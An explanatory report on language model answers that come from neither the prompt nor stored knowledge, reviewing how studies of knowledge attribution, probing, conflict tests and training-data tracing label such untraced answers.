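# Language model answers that come from neither the prompt nor stored knowledge

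## What does it mean for an answer to come from neither the prompt nor stored knowledge?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It works from its prompt and its weights. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the question, any instructions, and any documents a search system has fetched. The weights are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and they hold many facts from the training text. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) call what a model takes from the prompt contextual knowledge and what its weights store parametric knowledge. An answer can rest on either, or on neither if the model makes a specific claim that was not in the prompt and that it never learned.

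A model can take a person's birthplace from the prompt, recall it from stored knowledge, or give one that comes from neither. If a user pastes in a short biography that says an architect was born in Leeds and asks where she was born, the model answers "Leeds", and would do so even if her name had never appeared in its training text. Given only the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model can answer "Honolulu" from memory. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" as its example of a prompt about a person the model has no relevant knowledge of. The model may still answer with a city, such as "Portland".

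The literature has no settled name for an answer like "Portland". A convenient one is "untraced answer", meaning an answer whose specific claim is neither in the prompt nor, according to the researcher's test, among the facts the model has stored.

### What "neither" leaves out

A model computes every output from its prompt and its weights, plus some random numbers if it samples, so an answer that comes from "neither" still has a cause. For the answer "Portland", the prompt supplies a name and a phrase that calls for a city. The weights supply English grammar, the information that Portland is a city, and perhaps a faint association between names of that sort and American places. Neither the prompt nor the weights supply a fact that ties this woman to any place.

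Good answers also mix the two sources. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about which role an actress played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text names the actress but not the role, so the model has to take the name from the text and the role from memory. Each step has a source, even though neither source contains the whole answer. An answer is untraced if at least one step comes from neither source.

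### The four cases

A two-by-two table is usually used to sort questions by whether the model has stored the answer and whether the prompt supplies it. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) built one from real data in *Divide-Then-Align*. To test memory, they asked the model each question several times with no documents and counted the fact as stored if the share of correct answers passed a threshold. To test the prompt, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether the retrieved passages contained or directly implied the right answer. The counts below are for the model Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

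| | Right answer in the retrieved text | Right answer not in the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers correctly unaided | Text or memory could supply it: 3,229 questions | Only memory could supply it: 1,721 |
| Model does not answer correctly unaided | Only the text could supply it: 3,387 | Neither could supply it: 2,976 |

Untraced answers fall in the bottom right cell, which holds 26% of the questions here. Across the three models and three question sets that Sun and colleagues counted, the share ranged from 24% to 43%. The models were fairly small and the retriever fetched only three passages, so these shares are weak evidence about current systems.

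The table sorts questions, but being untraced is a property of answers, so the table can classify answers only roughly. A model can store the right fact and still give a different answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, collected questions that a model had answered correctly in six out of six attempts, then changed the surrounding prompt. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. The share was largest when the prompt already contained some false answers, but even an instruction to be factual and precise caused some errors. Under that instruction, Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific Ocean, although it had previously placed it correctly in the Indian Ocean. "Pacific" was not in the prompt and was not the fact the model had shown it could recall, so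 the answer counts as untraced even though the question belongs in the table's top row.

Prompting can correct more of these errors than errors that occur because the model lacks the fact. When Simhi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for factual answers despite any faults in the text, it corrected between 9% and 51% of the wrong answers where the model had the fact, and at most about 3% where it did not.

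An answer can also be counted in the "neither" cell when it does have a source, because both of the checks behind the table look for the *correct* answer. This happens when a model repeats a popular misconception it learned in training, or copies a wrong date from a retrieved passage. Joren and colleagues avoid the second problem by asking only whether the text supports some plausible answer, true or false. Their definition also requires more than the right words appearing in the text. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. On 115 examples labelled by people, checking for the correct answer string gave the right verdict 81% of the time, compared with 93% for a language model that applied the fuller definition.

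### How researchers test what a model knows

It is easier to tell whether an answer is in the prompt than whether the model has it stored, because nobody can look a fact up in the weights. Researchers instead infer what a model has stored from how it behaves. The basic method is to ask the question without any supporting text. In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) define known knowledge as the questions a model answers correctly without context. After surveying the field, they remark that no single approach is correct.

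Studies differ in how strictly they test whether a model knows a fact. Brink and colleagues try three prompt formats and count a fact as known if any of them produces the right name. They call this an operational proxy and deliberately lean towards "known", because they would rather discard an example than keep one where both sources might contribute to the answer. Simhi and colleagues require a correct answer every time.

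If one correct answer in many attempts counts as knowledge, a model can pass by luck. A blind guess that is right one time in twenty has about a 79% chance of being right at least once in thirty independent attempts (1 − 0.95³⁰). Requiring six correct answers out of six makes such luck rare, since even on a yes-or-no question random guessing would succeed only once in 64 tries. But it does not rule out guesses that are right for a systematic reason. A model that places anyone with a Swedish-sounding name in Sweden will be right about the author Astrid Lindgren every time. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 prompts that earlier researchers had treated as facts known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on surface cues for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects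 too obscure for it to have memorised.

The recall test also misses facts that the model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model has *encoded* from facts that it *knows*. To test encoding, they show the model the Wikipedia passage in which the fact occurs, cut off just before the answer, and count the fact as encoded if the model can either complete the text or answer a direct question. To count as known, the model must correctly answer four ordinary questions about the fact without the passage, two of them reversed. For example, it must be able to say both which band first played at the Boardwalk club and where Oasis played their first gig. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering directly. Letting the models reason before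 answering cut the failures to 11–12%. Reasoning also lets models make educated guesses, so Calderon and colleagues switch it off when they test encoding.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to score candidate answers from the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts. It is debatable whether this counts as knowledge, since the right answer had to be given to the model first, but it would also be strange to say that the model never learned it.

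The other common test is whether a model's answers agree across paraphrases, and its rationale is partly philosophical. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and ask how each would apply to a language model. Under one definition, a lucky guess is not knowledge because a guess is not a belief, and beliefs come with other beliefs that fit them. Under another, it is not knowledge because the guesser has no justification. If a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but a reworded version with "Hamburg", there is some reason to suspect a guess. Saynova and colleagues make this idea a rule by counting a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the query.

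Agreement across paraphrases is evidence that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can come from a cue as easily as from a fact. Saynova and colleagues also ran the test on invented people, about whom no model can have learned anything, and found thousands of confident predictions. Disagreement is imperfect evidence that a fact isn't stored, because a model may produce a stored fact under only some wordings. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count a fact as accessible if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer, and find that the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases. They point out that further attempts can only move a question from "inaccessible" to "accessible", so the inaccessible share is an upper bound. They also checked that their paraphrases did not leak hints about the answer, but this doesn't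 rule out lucky guesses, which matter under such a lenient rule. Among the wrongly answered questions that some rewording could fix, the typical question was answered correctly in only 13–17% of the thirty paraphrases.

Calderon and colleagues report that phrasing had no significant effect. They compared two styles of phrasing across the whole set of facts and found neither harder overall, so their result is probably consistent with rephrasing changing whether a model answers a single question correctly.

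### Lucky guesses and faulty memories

An answer can be true and still untraced, as the model's would be if Brenda Johnston does come from Portland. Joren and colleagues found that large models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. They attributed most of these correct answers to memory, but some remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without any text. A few of the reasons they list are chance, as when a question asks for yes or no, or which of two bands has more members. Sun and colleagues train their model against giving the correct answer when neither source supports it, because they argue that rewarding it would encourage speculation.

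A false answer can still have a good source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with training data ending in September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Paris has hosted since, so the answer is out of date, but it matches what the model learned.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Most people would call an answer that comes from neither the prompt nor stored knowledge a hallucination, but that word has had several meanings. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation research, it came to mean any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. Later it widened to include fluent text that is factually wrong. In their test case, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives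 at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher may call that reply a hallucination, though someone who studies general question answering may not.

Two narrower terms, "faithfulness error" and "factuality error", are more useful. A faithfulness error misuses or contradicts the text in the prompt, while a factuality error is a false claim about the world. Neither term indicates where the answer came from. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) divides factuality errors into contradictions of real facts and outright fabrications, but a model could contradict a fact either by guessing or by recalling a mistake. Bang and colleagues propose separating factuality from hallucination and using "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the prompt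 or the training data. Their definition comes closest to describing an answer that comes from neither the prompt nor stored knowledge. They count a model's warm description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, as a hallucination, but not the Tokyo answer. Their definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders seldom have a model's training data to compare with its output. In the rest of this report, "hallucination" means any fluent statement that is false or unsupported, whatever the cause.

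"Confabulation" has conflicting definitions. In ordinary use it means an invented specific answer given as if known. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, restrict it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes another variant. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. Kim and colleagues use the same word for a confident error that no rewording or resampling corrects. By that definition the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because some attempts succeed, but a misconception learned in training and repeated every time is one. Both definitions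 include the case where a model gives Brenda Johnston a birthplace that changes from run to run and is never right.

### Inside the model

Much of the later evidence comes from measurements inside the model, and describing them requires a few terms. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer revises them. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state.

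Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "of" at the end of a prompt can receive information about "Obama" near the start. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every possible next token. It can choose the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

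Cheang and colleagues summarise earlier work, which found that a model recalls a stored fact in three steps. The early layers add attributes of the person to the hidden states of the subject, "Barack Obama". Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token. The upper layers then select the attribute needed to complete the sentence, "Honolulu".

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden-state vector *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability: *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Brink and colleagues train such probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain enough information to separate the examples it was given, but the model may not use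 that information, and the probe may have learned a different property from the one the researcher intended.

The usual score for a probe or other detector is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a wrong answer, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The method of Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 at detecting wrong answers, so it ranked a wrong answer above a right one in about four out of five pairs. AUROC does not reflect how common wrong answers are, so when wrong answers are rare, a detector with a good score can still raise mostly false alarms.

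## How do tests that separate prompt from memory label these answers?

Many tests of source attribution use prompts that contradict the model's memory. Suppose a prompt states that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, and the model must then complete "Elvis Presley is a citizen of". If it writes "Japan", it probably took the answer from the prompt. If it writes "the USA", it used what it learned in training. If it writes "Brazil", the test has no good label for the answer, and researchers have usually discarded such answers.

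### The conflict design

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues used this design to make training data for a probe. They started from ParaRel, a collection of subject-relation-object facts such as (Norway, capital city, Oslo). They gave a model each subject and relation without any supporting text, along with a short description of the kind of answer they wanted and one worked example. They counted whatever the model wrote as its parametric knowledge, even if it was false, because they were studying what the model had learned, not what is true. They dropped cases where the answer resembled the subject, such as "Princeton" for the location of Princeton University Press, which left about 3,600 cases per model.

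To choose the contradictions, they ranked the other objects that occur with the same relation by the probability the model gave them, and kept the three least probable for each case. A model is very unlikely to produce such an object from memory, so if it does, it almost certainly copied the object from the prompt. They then put the false statement before the question and asked again. They labeled the new answer "contextual" if it matched the planted object, "parametric" if it matched the model's original answer, and "not defined" otherwise.

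Tighidet and colleagues discarded the "not defined" answers, then drew equal numbers of contextual and parametric cases from the rest, about 2,000 prompts per model. They trained linear classifiers on each model's internal activations. The best classifier was right 87% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It read layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the last token of the relation in the question. As expected, classifiers that read the first token of the prompt did no better than chance, because that token comes before the contradiction. In some cases the scores varied with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, depending on which contextual examples the random draw kept. Still, the activations carry some information about whether a model will repeat a planted falsehood or return to its original answer. It is unknown how the classifiers would label an answer that does neither, since the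 data included no such answers.

### What falls under "not defined"

The paper prints three examples of the discarded label.

| Subject and relation | Model's original answer | Planted answer | Answer after the planted statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Appignanesi, citizenship | the UK | Finland | France |
| Harney County, capital city | Oregon | Taiwan | Burns |
| Craiova, continent | Europe | India | Romania |

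"France" is the kind of answer one would expect to find under this label, because Llama-3-8B had originally answered the UK and the prompt said Finland. The label means only that the answer matched neither string. It doesn't prove that the model guessed, because the model may have learned something that links Appignanesi to France.

"Burns", however, is correct, because Burns is the seat of Harney County, Oregon. Llama-3-8B is unlikely to have guessed the name of a small town, so it had probably stored the fact, and the original question failed to bring it out. The model answered that question with "Oregon", which is the county's state rather than its seat. The test treated "Oregon" as the model's stored knowledge, so it had no label for "Burns".

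Craiova is a city in Romania, so Pythia-1.4B gave a true fact about the subject in reply to a question about something else. The planted word "India" names a country, not a continent, and may have led the model to name a country too. This is a guess from one example, and the paper does not test it.

The three illustrations show that "not defined" is a leftover category, which can hold recalled facts and misplaced facts as well as untraced answers, but they are too few to show how common each kind is. One likely reason for the mix is that the two questions differ in more than the planted statement. The original question came with a description and a worked example, and the printed versions of the later prompt have neither. A change of wording alone can alter an answer. Asking the later question with an unrelated statement in place of the contradiction would show how often this happens.

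Untraced answers can also end up in the parametric class, because the test counts any original answer as stored knowledge, even a guess. If a model guesses that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, then reads that she was born in Cairo and still answers "Portland", the test labels the answer parametric. Tighidet and colleagues note that false original answers occur when a subject is obscure and the model saw too few examples of it, which is also when guesses are most likely.

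They also counted how often each subject appears in The Pile, a large public collection of text. For three of the four models, subjects with parametric answers appeared more often than subjects with "not defined" answers, which fits the idea that models give "not defined" answers when they have learned little about a subject. But there was no such difference for Pythia-1.4B, the only one of the four trained on The Pile. For the others, The Pile was a stand-in for training data that the researchers could not see.

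A follow-up study, *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025), kept the third label, "not defined". It tested "entropy neurons", a handful of units in a model's last layer that change how spread out its output probabilities are but have little effect on their order. The researchers switched these neurons off by fixing each at its average value, then recorded which answers changed label. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the "not defined" answers became contextual and 3.1% became parametric, while fewer than 1% of the contextual or parametric answers changed label. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the label of only about 0.3% of the "not defined" answers.

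In all five models, more than 90% of the "not defined" answers stayed "not defined", which suggests that few were close calls in which a listed candidate nearly won. In GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, the parametric answers were less stable than the "not defined" ones. Both studies show the number of "not defined" answers only in bar charts, without figures, so neither provides a usable rate.

### Later tests with two labels

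Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the conflict design to systems that answer from retrieved passages and cite them. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared both in the model's answer and in the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They labeled the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. By this test, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory, depending on the model.

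Abbas and colleagues discarded answers that gave neither number, which made up 19–24% of the records. For every model, this group was larger than the group they labelled parametric. Some of the discarded answers may be untraced, but others may have left the number out because the questions call for long answers. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are biased if the discarded answers differ systematically from the rest, and that their method cannot check for this.

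Their results also show that the labels depend on the planted value. When they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of decided claims from Qwen2.5-7B counted as parametric. The share rose to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years, presumably because the model was less likely to adopt a less plausible date. Tighidet and colleagues always planted the objects to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so their labels may also reflect how models respond to implausible statements in particular.

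An early version of the method replaced the number in the text of each passage but mistakenly left it in the title. A model could therefore copy "2016" from the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and have its answer labelled "parametric", even though the answer came from the prompt. In 31% to 95% of the cases originally labelled parametric, depending on the model, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this mistake roughly halved the measured rates.

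Some tests have no label for answers that come from neither source. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives a model a false capital city in the prompt and labels the response "memorized" if the model favours the true capital and "in-context" if it favours the false one. One version of the test compares the probabilities of those two names and assigns the label of the more probable one. Suppose the question is about France, and the model gives Lyon a probability of 60%, Paris 3% and the false capital from the prompt 1%. The test labels the response "memorized", although the model would most likely have answered "Lyon".

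Asking the model where its answer came from can have the same limitation. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) showed four models a one-sentence document and a question. After each answer, they asked for its source and allowed only the words "context" and "knowledge". They used facts that each model could recall unaided, and kept only runs in which both the answer and the reported source were as expected. Most runs passed. The main exception was OLMo-3-7B, which failed 18–19% of runs with an irrelevant document, mostly by refusing to answer.

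Afendulev and colleagues' main finding is that a model's report of its source depends on something left over from answering. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the reported source. The reported source changed every time, however, when the researchers replaced the internal vectors that the model had stored while processing the question and answer with those from a run that had seen a different document. They could not tell whether what is left over is a record of which source the model used or of which sources were available. The experiment included no untraced answers, so what a model would report after one is an open question. Neither of the words the model was permitted to use would have been true of such an answer.

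### AttriWiki: one source at a time

Brink and colleagues object to the conflict design because it mixes where an answer comes from with how a model settles a disagreement. Their alternative, AttriWiki, has about 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model, each of which is supposed to make only one source available.

They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked out up to three names in each. A name passed their recall test if any of three prompts got the model to produce it. For King Henry III, in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, one prompt was a dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king and Bob tells her. Another was a direct question, and the third was the passage, cut off just before the name. About half of the names passed.

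When the tested model knew a name, the language model GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so that the tested model would have to use memory. When the name was unknown, GPT-4o-mini kept it and removed a different name, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a passage had been edited. It then added an unfinished sentence for the tested model to complete, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". The examples cover two of the four possible combinations, known names that are absent from the passage and unknown names that are present in it.

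| | Name is in the passage | Name is not in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model can recall the name | Not in the training data | Labelled parametric |
| Model cannot recall the name | Labelled contextual | Not in the training data |

The probe reads hidden states from all layers at once. It gives each layer ℓ a weight *α*ₗ, and training adjusts these weights, which are positive and add up to 1. It then blends the layers' hidden states into one vector and converts that vector into a probability:

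*h̄* = Σₗ *α*ₗ*h*ₗ

*p*(parametric) = σ(*w*·*h̄* + *b*)

The second line is an ordinary linear probe applied to the blended vector. The probability of "contextual" is whatever remains, 1 − *p*.

Brink and colleagues score the probe by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Each class's F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of that class's cases it finds. On held-out examples, the layer-weighted probe scored 0.91–0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94–0.96 at the last token of the name. A probe that used only the final layer scored 0.84 at the first token. Classifiers given only the passage's text scored 0.65–0.67, so the wording of the passages only partly predicts the class.

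The probe also worked on questions from other datasets. SQuAD is a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, and Brink and colleagues removed those that a model could answer without the paragraph. The probe labeled 92–99.6% of the remaining answers contextual. It labeled 95.5–99.6% of answers parametric on WebQuestions, which has no supporting text. On ParaRel conflicts, which it had not been trained on, it outperformed a probe built by the method of Tighidet and colleagues on all three models, for example by 0.77 to 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B. Brink and colleagues excluded ParaRel answers that matched neither source, so this comparison leaves out the same cases as the original study.

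They made three further checks with altered versions of SQuAD:

- They paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random paragraphs. The probe labelled 92% of the answers parametric, so it does more than notice that some text is present.
- They kept the right paragraph for questions that the model could also answer unaided. The probe labelled 87.1% of these answers contextual, so it does more than detect that the model has stored the fact.
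- They used paragraphs that contained the words of the answer in an unrelated context, as a decoy. Accuracy fell to 72%. A more complex probe, with an extra layer of its own, fell to 54%, close to guessing.

The 87.1% is harder to interpret than the other two results. When the prompt and the model's memory both contain the answer, nobody knows which one the model used, so the figure could reflect either a preference for the prompt or a bias in the probe. Abbas and colleagues had a similar problem. Their best detector compared a model's output probabilities with and without the passages, and worked mainly by detecting what the model knew. Yet of 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made from memory, 191 followed the edited passage.

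### The missing case

AttriWiki has no example in which the name is missing from both the model's memory and the passage. The three checks and the error analysis have none either. The error analysis pairs known facts with irrelevant paragraphs and unknown facts with relevant ones. In that analysis, Brink and colleagues found that errors were up to about 70% more likely when the model needed its memory but the probe detected reliance on the paragraph, and about 30% more likely in the reverse case.

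A probe with two classes must still return a verdict on the missing case. Consider three answers, with invented numbers for the probe's weighted sum *w*·*h̄* + *b*:

| Answer | Actual source | Weighted sum | *p*(parametric) | *p*(contextual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honolulu", for Barack Obama | Memory | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "Leeds", for the architect in the pasted biography | Prompt | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
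| "Portland", for Brenda Johnston | Neither | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The probe labels "Portland" parametric with 69% confidence, but that doesn't mean the model probably remembers where Johnston was born. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the probe cannot give both sources a low score. It was also never trained on answers that came from neither source, so training did not push the probabilities for such answers towards 0.5. The weighted sum could equally have been 2.5, which would make the probability 0.92.

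No study has directly tested which label untraced answers would usually receive, but some evidence suggests "parametric". All three checks on SQuAD are consistent with a probe that detects whether the passage supplies the answer and labels everything else parametric. On WebQuestions, the researchers counted every answer as parametric, whether or not the model knew the fact, because the prompt contained no source. The probe gave the same label to 99.6% of Mistral-7B's answers. Unless that model answered almost every question correctly, the probe must have labelled many wrong answers parametric, and some of those were presumably guesses. A prompt with an irrelevant passage might give a different result, because the model might take something from the passage.

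### What a third class or a reject threshold would need

Adding a third class is mathematically easy. The probe computes one score per class, exponentiates each, and divides by the total. If "Portland" scored −1 for contextual, 0.5 for parametric and 2 for neither, the probabilities would be 4%, 18% and 79%. The probe could instead have two separate yes-or-no outputs, one for the prompt and one for memory. Both could then be low for an answer that came from neither source, and both could be high for a fact found in both.

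The difficult part is the training data. The AttriWiki researchers could produce candidates with their own tools by also deleting from the passages the names that a model failed to recall. Another possible source is *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that sorts errors by cause. Its "knowledge missing" category is built from invented entities, non-public information and news that appeared after most of the tested models had been trained.

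Each candidate would still need checking, because a model that lacks the fact may decline to answer or copy another name from the passage, and neither is an untraced answer. Failing three recall tests also doesn't prove a fact is absent, since Calderon and colleagues found that even frontier models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. Questions about invented people avoid that problem, but a probe trained on them might learn to recognise made-up names, so it would also have to pass a test on real, obscure people.

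A reject threshold keeps the two classes but leaves an answer unlabeled when *p* is near the middle, for instance between 0.2 and 0.8. This would leave "Portland" unlabeled at 0.69 but not at 0.92. It would also reject ordinary borderline cases, including answers that both sources support. Researchers would not need to train the probe on untraced answers, but they would still need a collection of known ones to set the threshold and to show that such answers score in the middle.

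The tests by Brink et al., Abbas et al. and Afendulev et al. have no explicit "neither" class. The closest 2026 work to a reject option is Luo's *You Only Pass Once*. Luo averaged a model's hidden states over contexts that contain the answer to a question, subtracted the average over contexts that do not, and used the resulting direction to score new cases. The system abstains when the score is low. With Qwen2.5-7B, the decision whether to abstain was correct 83% of the time on the question set used to fit the direction. On other sets, accuracy was lower by an average of less than 3 percentage points.

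This score indicates whether the context contains an answer, but not whether the model remembers one. With no biography in the prompt, it should reject both "Honolulu" and "Portland". Isolating untraced answers would require a second score for memory, and how well the two scores would work together is untested.

### Detectors based on training data

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case that the conflict design avoids, in which a retrieved passage was also in the training data. A model can then produce text that agrees with the passage without having used it. The output looks the same whether or not the model used the passage.

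The researchers had no examples with a known source, so they used training-set membership as a substitute. They gave each of nine models Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, and passages from after February 2018, which the benchmark treats as unseen. They ran each model with and without each passage and took the difference between the two hidden states at selected layers. They reduced each difference to a single number, its length along a chosen direction, and trained a classifier to tell seen passages from unseen ones. The classifier's AUROC was 0.71–0.95, while methods that used only the probability of the text scored 0.55–0.60. Matching the two groups of passages by topic changed the classifier's score by less than 0.06 on the three models where they tested this.

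On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method scored 0.48–0.55, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's seen and unseen texts coming from different kinds of source. This explanation isn't very convincing, since such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. Another possibility is that the good scores on Wikipedia partly reflect the age of the passages, because all of the unseen ones are newer and matching by topic does not remove that difference.

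Even a perfect version of this detector would not identify the source of an answer, because a model may read a familiar passage from the prompt like any other text, and an unfamiliar passage may repeat things the model learned elsewhere. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that a model's internal activity differs, on average, between the two groups of passages.

Membership in the training data is a property of a document, not of a claim, which is a further problem for untraced answers. A model may not have stored what a training document says. Wikipedia is a common training source, yet the models in AttriWiki failed to recall about half of the names tested. Suppose a model was trained on an article about an architect that doesn't mention where she was born. If a user pastes in the article and asks for her birthplace, the detector may correctly identify the passage as training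 data, but the model can still answer "Portland" without any fact to support it.

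## Can these answers be traced to training data?

Researchers can probe a model's internal activity to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. They can also look for the answer's origin in the training data, either by searching the text for the claim or by estimating which documents made the model more likely to produce it. A search can show that a false answer had a source, but showing that an answer had no source is much harder.

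### Three types of error

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, Llama-3-70B and OLMo-7B, on 10,923 prompts. The prompts covered nine tasks, including writing code, summarising news articles and describing historical events. The researchers split about 150,000 responses into individual claims and checked them against references such as the official index of Python packages. For several tasks, they then searched training text for the origins of the false claims and sorted those claims into three types.

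| Type | What the training data contains | Example, if a model says that Barack Obama was born in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | News articles that say he was born in Hawaii |
| B | An incorrect fact, or a fact taken out of context | Conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya |
| C | Neither | No page that says where he was born |

An error can be both Type A and Type B, as this one probably would be for a model trained on the open web.

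Type A errors, like Type C errors, can be untraced. If the training data gives "Hawaii" as the answer and never "Kenya", the model could have learned the right answer but had no source for the wrong one. Only the Type B label identifies a source for the false claim.

The clearest figures are for software packages. Models sometimes write code that imports nonexistent packages, and Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for the names of these packages.

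| Model | Text searched | Invented package names found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The researchers counted the names they found as Type B errors. When they read some of the matching documents, they saw how a model could have picked up a name that doesn't work. The name might belong to a file in someone's own project, an outdated package, a function inside another package, or a program in a different language. Some matches are weak evidence, because invented names such as "container" and "my_class" would appear in almost any large collection of web text, whether or not the model learned them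 there.

Questions about senators' education gave a different result. The prompts asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. The right answer was always no, so a model that said yes had to name a senator who hadn't gone there. The researchers examined 500 cases from Llama and OLMo models and found that C4 often contained the senator's real college, which makes these Type A errors for the Llama models. They published the counts only as a chart.

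HALoGEN prints no figure showing that Type C errors dominate any task. The nearest case is a set of prompts about meetings that could not have happened, such as "the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt". Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. They classified most of the errors as Type A or Type C depending on whether the training text gave both people's birth and death dates, which a model could have used to work out that they never met. In either case, probably no document described the meeting. The prompt supplied the false idea that the two had met, but any details the model added about the place or the conversation probably cannot be traced to the prompt or the training text.

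Summaries by OLMo-7B are another likely example. Of 50 false statements in them, 46% added something that was not in the article being summarized. The researchers looked at ten relevant training documents for each added claim they could check, and found no support for any of the claims. Ten documents are a very small sample of OLMo's training data, so other documents may have contained the claims.

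### Why a failed search proves little

The first obstacle is access to the training data, which was public for only one of the eight models in the package search, OLMo-7B. For the others, the researchers substituted collections that the developers might have used or that resembled their data. If a package name is missing from C4, Llama-3 may still have learned it from other data that Meta collected.

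Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, removed this obstacle for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, their system searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from later stages of training that teach the model to follow instructions. It takes about 4.5 seconds per response:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the response that appear word for word in the training data. An index that lists the whole corpus in alphabetical order, starting from every position, makes this fast.
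2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the words in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run and merges overlapping runs.
4. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response.

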